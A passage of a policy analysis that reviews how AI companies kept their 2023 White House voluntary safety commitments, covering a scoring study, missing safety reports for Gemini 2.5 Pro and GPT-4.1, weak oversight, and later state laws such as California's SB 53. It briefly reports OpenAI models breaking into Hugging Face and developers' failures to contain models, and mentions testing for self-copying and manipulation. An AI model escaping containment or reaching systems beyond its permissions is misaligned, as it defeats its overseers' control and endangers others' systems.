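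Morar and Trivedi warned that if the promises proved ineffective, they might anger members of Congress and regulators, who could then respond with badly designed rules. A new law would therefore not by itself show that the commitments had been a building block. Legislators might have used the tests and reports that companies produced under the promises, or they might have acted because the promises failed. And if Drexel was right about near misses, a law passed after a serious AI accident might result more from the accident than from the commitments.

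## How the judgements of 2023 compare with the later record

Critics and defenders of the commitments disagreed about whether companies would keep their promises, whether anyone would check, and whether binding law would follow. There is now evidence on all three questions, although most of it concerns what companies published rather than what they did in private.

### How sixteen companies scored

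Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published the most thorough test in August 2025. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the detailed text. Two questions covered the promise on bug bounties, for example, and seven covered the promise on public reports. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all sixteen signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

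The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. It had signed only in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product, so it had about five months to publish anything before the researchers' cutoff. It earned its four points for belonging to a government-run consortium, describing what its models could do, and publishing research on AI safety and on privacy.

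| Commitment | Average score | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | The eight companies that made audio or images averaged 84%; the others had nothing to label |
| Public reports | 64% | All sixteen described their model's capabilities, but only five got the point for safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
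| Information sharing | 53% | All sixteen belonged to a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government non-public information |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all five risk areas |
| Society's great challenges | 35% | No company had a lasting programme to help citizens understand AI |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored nothing |
| Model weights | 17% | Only five companies published any relevant evidence |

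The study's detailed results give a figure of 23% for model weights, rather than 17%, because they give Palantir full marks on the grounds that it does not appear to develop frontier models. The 17% figure counts Palantir as zero.

Some of these results support the critics of 2023. Every company described its model's capabilities, which also helps to sell the model, while far fewer published safety results. The duty to join a forum was as easy to meet as it had looked, since membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium was enough. The vague promise on societal risks scored higher than the precise one on bug bounties. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step towards a vague goal, even if the company also did something that worked against that goal. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption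 on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

### What a zero means

A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had done what it promised, so a zero does not prove a breach. Apple, for example, wrote that it had red-teamed its models with people and automated tools, but it got no points for red-teaming because it had not described which risks the tests covered or shown that they formed a detailed programme. It may still have tested for every risk on the White House list.

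A score of zero is weaker evidence on model-weight security than on the other commitments, because the companies never promised to publish their security arrangements. Wang and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that, for each part of the promise, at least one company had publicly shown that it complied, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. Anthropic, for example, was the only frontier developer to show that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

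Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish, but a zero can still reflect strict scoring. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia published some safety results but did not get the point for safety evaluations because the results did not cover the most severe risks, such as chemical and biological weapons. The detailed text of the commitments does not clearly require companies to publish results on those risks, and it allows them to withhold findings about dangerous capabilities.

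The score for bug bounties is too low for another reason. Under the detailed text, a company could either set up a new bounty or add its AI systems to an existing one, but the study gave one point for each. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta therefore got half marks for meeting the commitment. If either option counts, eight of the sixteen companies complied, including all seven that signed in July. The eight that scored nothing are harder to excuse, because a bounty can hardly work if outsiders don't know about it.

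Other choices made the scores too high. Seven of Palantir's 14 points in the detailed results are for securing and labelling things it does not make. Cohere got its point for outside red-teaming by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the promise was for a detailed testing programme. The 53% average is therefore best read as a rough measure of how much relevant activity the companies had documented.

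Wang and colleagues looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, including the months before anyone signed, so their scores do not measure how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. OpenAI got full marks for a bug bounty that it already had when it signed. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024. They were among the largest and best-funded developers, so they might have scored highest without the forum or the promises.

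FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after the 2024 election, likewise found it unclear whether companies had acted only because of the pledge. But it cited some evidence that the pledge had made them more open about their progress, since Google and Salesforce had both published updates.

### The first anniversary

In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories whether they were keeping their word, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, public reports and the reporting of flaws by outsiders. The University of Michigan School of Information reported that Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the university, saw "some good practices" but thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be"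 on governance and rights.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The bug bounty commitment mentions "unsafe behaviors" as something a bounty might cover, but Stein-Perlman thought the wording was so loose that even a bounty excluding many problems with models arguably complied.

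He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the five areas the companies had promised to give significant attention. Meta confirmed that it had no specific test for this but said it assessed whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be an early sign that they could copy themselves. This is closer to a breach than the weak bounties are. Meta's defence is reasonable only if its cyber tests would have detected a model that could copy itself.

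Stein-Perlman and the scoring study by Wang and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about whether OpenAI had met one of the most precise promises on the list. He said the company's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, while the study gave OpenAI a point for including them. The study cites an OpenAI page from 2023, so a change of policy after Stein-Perlman's review does not explain the difference.

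In the most worrying report, Transformer, citing the Washington Post, wrote that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. It also reported that a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and had "basically failed at the process." OpenAI could still say it had red-teamed the model, because the commitments set no minimum for how long or how well a company should test. The scoring study deliberately excluded leaks and press reports, so its scores could not have reflected these accounts.

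### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

The clearest dispute over a broken promise began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Google called it the company's most capable model yet and promoted its lead on common benchmarks. Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model. That seems right on any reading of the scope clause, because the model was ahead of both the 2023 frontier and its rivals at the time.

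A Google manager said the company had not published a report because it considered the release "experimental", according to the campaign group PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had been tested before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". About two weeks later Google published a six-page document and said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version of the model. It told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025).

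Calling the release experimental is a poor defence. The promise covers "all new significant model public releases within scope", with no exception for previews, and anyone could use this model free of charge. Google has a better argument that the promise does not require the report to appear on the day of release, so a report three weeks late arguably still keeps it. But users are supposed to learn a model's limitations from these reports, and for three weeks they were using the model without one.

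The contents of the report are a more serious problem for Google. The sixth commitment requires the results of adversarial testing, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that the six-page report lacked key results. He suggested that Google either had not finished testing before the release or had decided to withhold its results until the model was available to everyone. If Google had not finished testing, it had also broken what most readers of the fact sheet understood as a promise to test before release. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct, and Google insisted that it had tested the model first.

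The dispute continued into the summer, when British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust, mainly over promises it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. According to Fortune (2025), Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Other companies had similar lapses that spring. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that writes long research reports, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. Critics also found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short and lacking in detail. Bankston called this pattern "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency".

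In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models did beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Whether OpenAI broke its reporting promise depends on how one reads the ambiguous scope clause in the July commitments. If the frontier moves with each release, the promise did not apply. If it stays where it was in July 2023, OpenAI almost certainly owed the public a report, since it had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4. The fixed reading is more natural, so GPT-4.1, though it received much less attention, is probably a stronger example of a broken promise than Gemini, for which Google did eventually publish something.

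In the same week, OpenAI revised its policy for deciding whether a model was safe to release. Kahn and Nolan reported that, before releasing a model, OpenAI would no longer separately assess the risk that it could manipulate people. OpenAI also said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Neither change broke the commitments, which never made release depend on test results.

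### Who checked

When White House officials announced the commitments, they said they would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but the White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. Wang and colleagues considered this a key flaw in the design.

Several companies reported on their own commitments, but their reports were not always convincing. Meta claimed to have kept the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the promise was about exchanging information with other companies and governments. Wang and colleagues did not count the published material, although Meta earned points for that promise in other ways. They also gave Salesforce no point for a bug bounty, which Salesforce cited without specifying whether it covered AI systems. They preferred a page on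 which Anthropic listed each of its voluntary commitments next to what it had done about it.

People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said it still intended to honour them. The episode supports the argument that a public promise is awkward to drop, since the company had to answer once the group noticed the removal. But it also shows how much that pressure depended on somebody happening to check the website.

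After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep the promises they had made to Biden. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Salesforce sent statements about working with the government or developing AI responsibly but did not directly answer the question. But Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the commitments covered. This would be true if they had already been doing the work for their own reasons.

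Journalists, campaigners and academics therefore did the checking. They found problems, but they had no right to see what companies kept private. Grant Fergusson of the privacy group EPIC told Transformer that even when companies claimed to have red-teamed their models thoroughly, "we don't actually know the results". The work was also slow. The full scoring study appeared two years after the first promises, and by then most of the models it assessed were out of date.

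The White House later improved its approach. Wang and colleagues noted that the voluntary commitments it negotiated in 2024 on image-based sexual abuse gave companies different duties to match their businesses.

### What happened in Washington

The first binding rules came three months after the first seven companies made their commitments, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for model weights and their red-teaming results.

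The order made parts of the first three commitments compulsory. Unlike the commitments, it gave officials a right to see test results. It covered models based on the computing power used to train them, with an initial threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a company could not avoid the rules by arguing about what "frontier" meant. But the order did not require models to pass the tests, and the results went to the government, not the public. *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation*, published by CITRIS, the research institute where Brandie Nonnecke worked, described the order as expanding the scope of the commitments.

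Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Defenders had valued the speed of executive action, but that speed also made the order easy for the next president to undo. The voluntary commitments survived because they did not depend on the order, as Wang and colleagues noted. Officials in 2023 had described the commitments as a bridge to government action, but for signatories they outlasted the order's rules.

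Congress has still not replaced the voluntary commitments with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, so release would finally depend on test results. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so the evaluators would not have to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

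### What the states turned into duties

California acted first. Its legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed a milder one, SB 53. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. It took effect in January 2026 and covers much of the same ground as the commitments:

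| 2023 promise | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks under a published framework and disclose the results. They can choose whether to use outside evaluators but must disclose their involvement |
| Information sharing | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Model weights | Large developers' frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights |
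| Outside reporting of flaws | No bounty, but protection for employees who report dangers |
| Watermarking | Nothing; California passed a separate labelling law, SB 942, in 2024 |
| Public reports | Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Research on societal risks | Nothing on bias, privacy or children |
| Society's great challenges | No duty on companies; the state is to plan a public computing platform for research |

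The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also addresses several of the gaps that critics found in 2023. It requires a developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, so Google could not comply by publishing three weeks late. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. This is close to what Ee and O'Brien had wanted, although the company still makes the decision. The law applies to any developer that meets its thresholds, including xAI, even though FedScoop found no public record that xAI ever signed the commitments.

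SB 53 is narrower than the promises in that it concentrates on catastrophic risks, while the sixth commitment also requires companies to discuss fairness and bias. A company could comply with the law without telling the public whether its model treated women and men differently.

Companies that already publish good safety reports have little extra to do. A developer can comply with that part of the law by putting the required information in its existing system card or model card (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But a company that stops publishing them now risks a penalty. Fortune (2026) reported that, in the watchdog's dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. No company faced a comparable risk over Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1.

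New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) described it as the first state law to do so. These audits are the closest measure so far to the independent checking that Morar and Trivedi asked for in 2023.

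All three laws still depend heavily on what companies know and disclose. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had avoided such failures. The following month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The 2023 commitments had the same gap, because they mostly covered models that companies were preparing to release.

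### Whether the promises helped or delayed the laws

The laws that followed the commitments contain several of the same duties, as people who saw the commitments as a building block expected. But the laws and the commitments could easily have had the same sources. OpenAI, for example, already published safety reports, so legislators could have copied the practice without the commitments. Officials were already preparing the executive order when they announced the commitments, so the order was not simply a response to how the commitments had worked.

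SB 53 appears to have arisen mostly from other causes. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* connected its provisions to an expert report that strongly emphasised transparency and appeared after Newsom's veto of SB 1047. According to the California Legislature, three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, gave the lack of a comprehensive federal framework as a reason for the state to lead.

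There is better evidence that people used the promises, and the companies' failures to keep them, to argue for a law. David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2024 that the White House commitments were "positive steps. But not enough". He gave the example of Facebook, which reduced the number of viral videos on its platform in 2018, after which TikTok supplied them instead. Bankston drew a similar conclusion from the missing Gemini report, telling Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept falling short, lawmakers would have to create transparency rules "that the companies can't shirk". Both men probably would have wanted a law anyway, but the promises gave them a standard that companies had accepted and could visibly fail to meet.

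The evidence that the commitments delayed legislation is weaker. If they did, bills on subjects they covered might have done worse than bills on other subjects. In September 2024 Newsom signed AB 2013, on training data, which the companies had promised nothing about, and vetoed SB 1047, on the safety of large models, which they had promised a good deal about. That is consistent with delay, but SB 1047 was also far more demanding, and Newsom signed a safety law a year later. The comparison is even less useful in Congress, where AI bills of every kind have struggled.

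Companies that signed the commitments did not consistently support binding rules. IBM told FedScoop in 2024 that it opposed mandatory third-party audits, which Illinois has since adopted. OpenAI fought California's law, then asked the state to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, linked that request to the company's recent security failures. The timing fits Bill Drexel's view that governments, and perhaps companies, tend to accept restraint after a near miss.

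On this evidence, the commitments probably made it slightly easier to argue for the state laws and had little effect on when they passed. They may have taken some pressure off Congress in 2023, but a federal law faced so many other obstacles that the commitments seem unlikely to have prevented one.

It is unclear how many of the promises still apply. The companies intended to keep them until similar regulations came into force, but did not say whether a state law would count. A large developer could argue that SB 53 has replaced its promises on public reports and model weights. It would have a much weaker case for dropping its promise to test its models for bias, which SB 53 does not cover.
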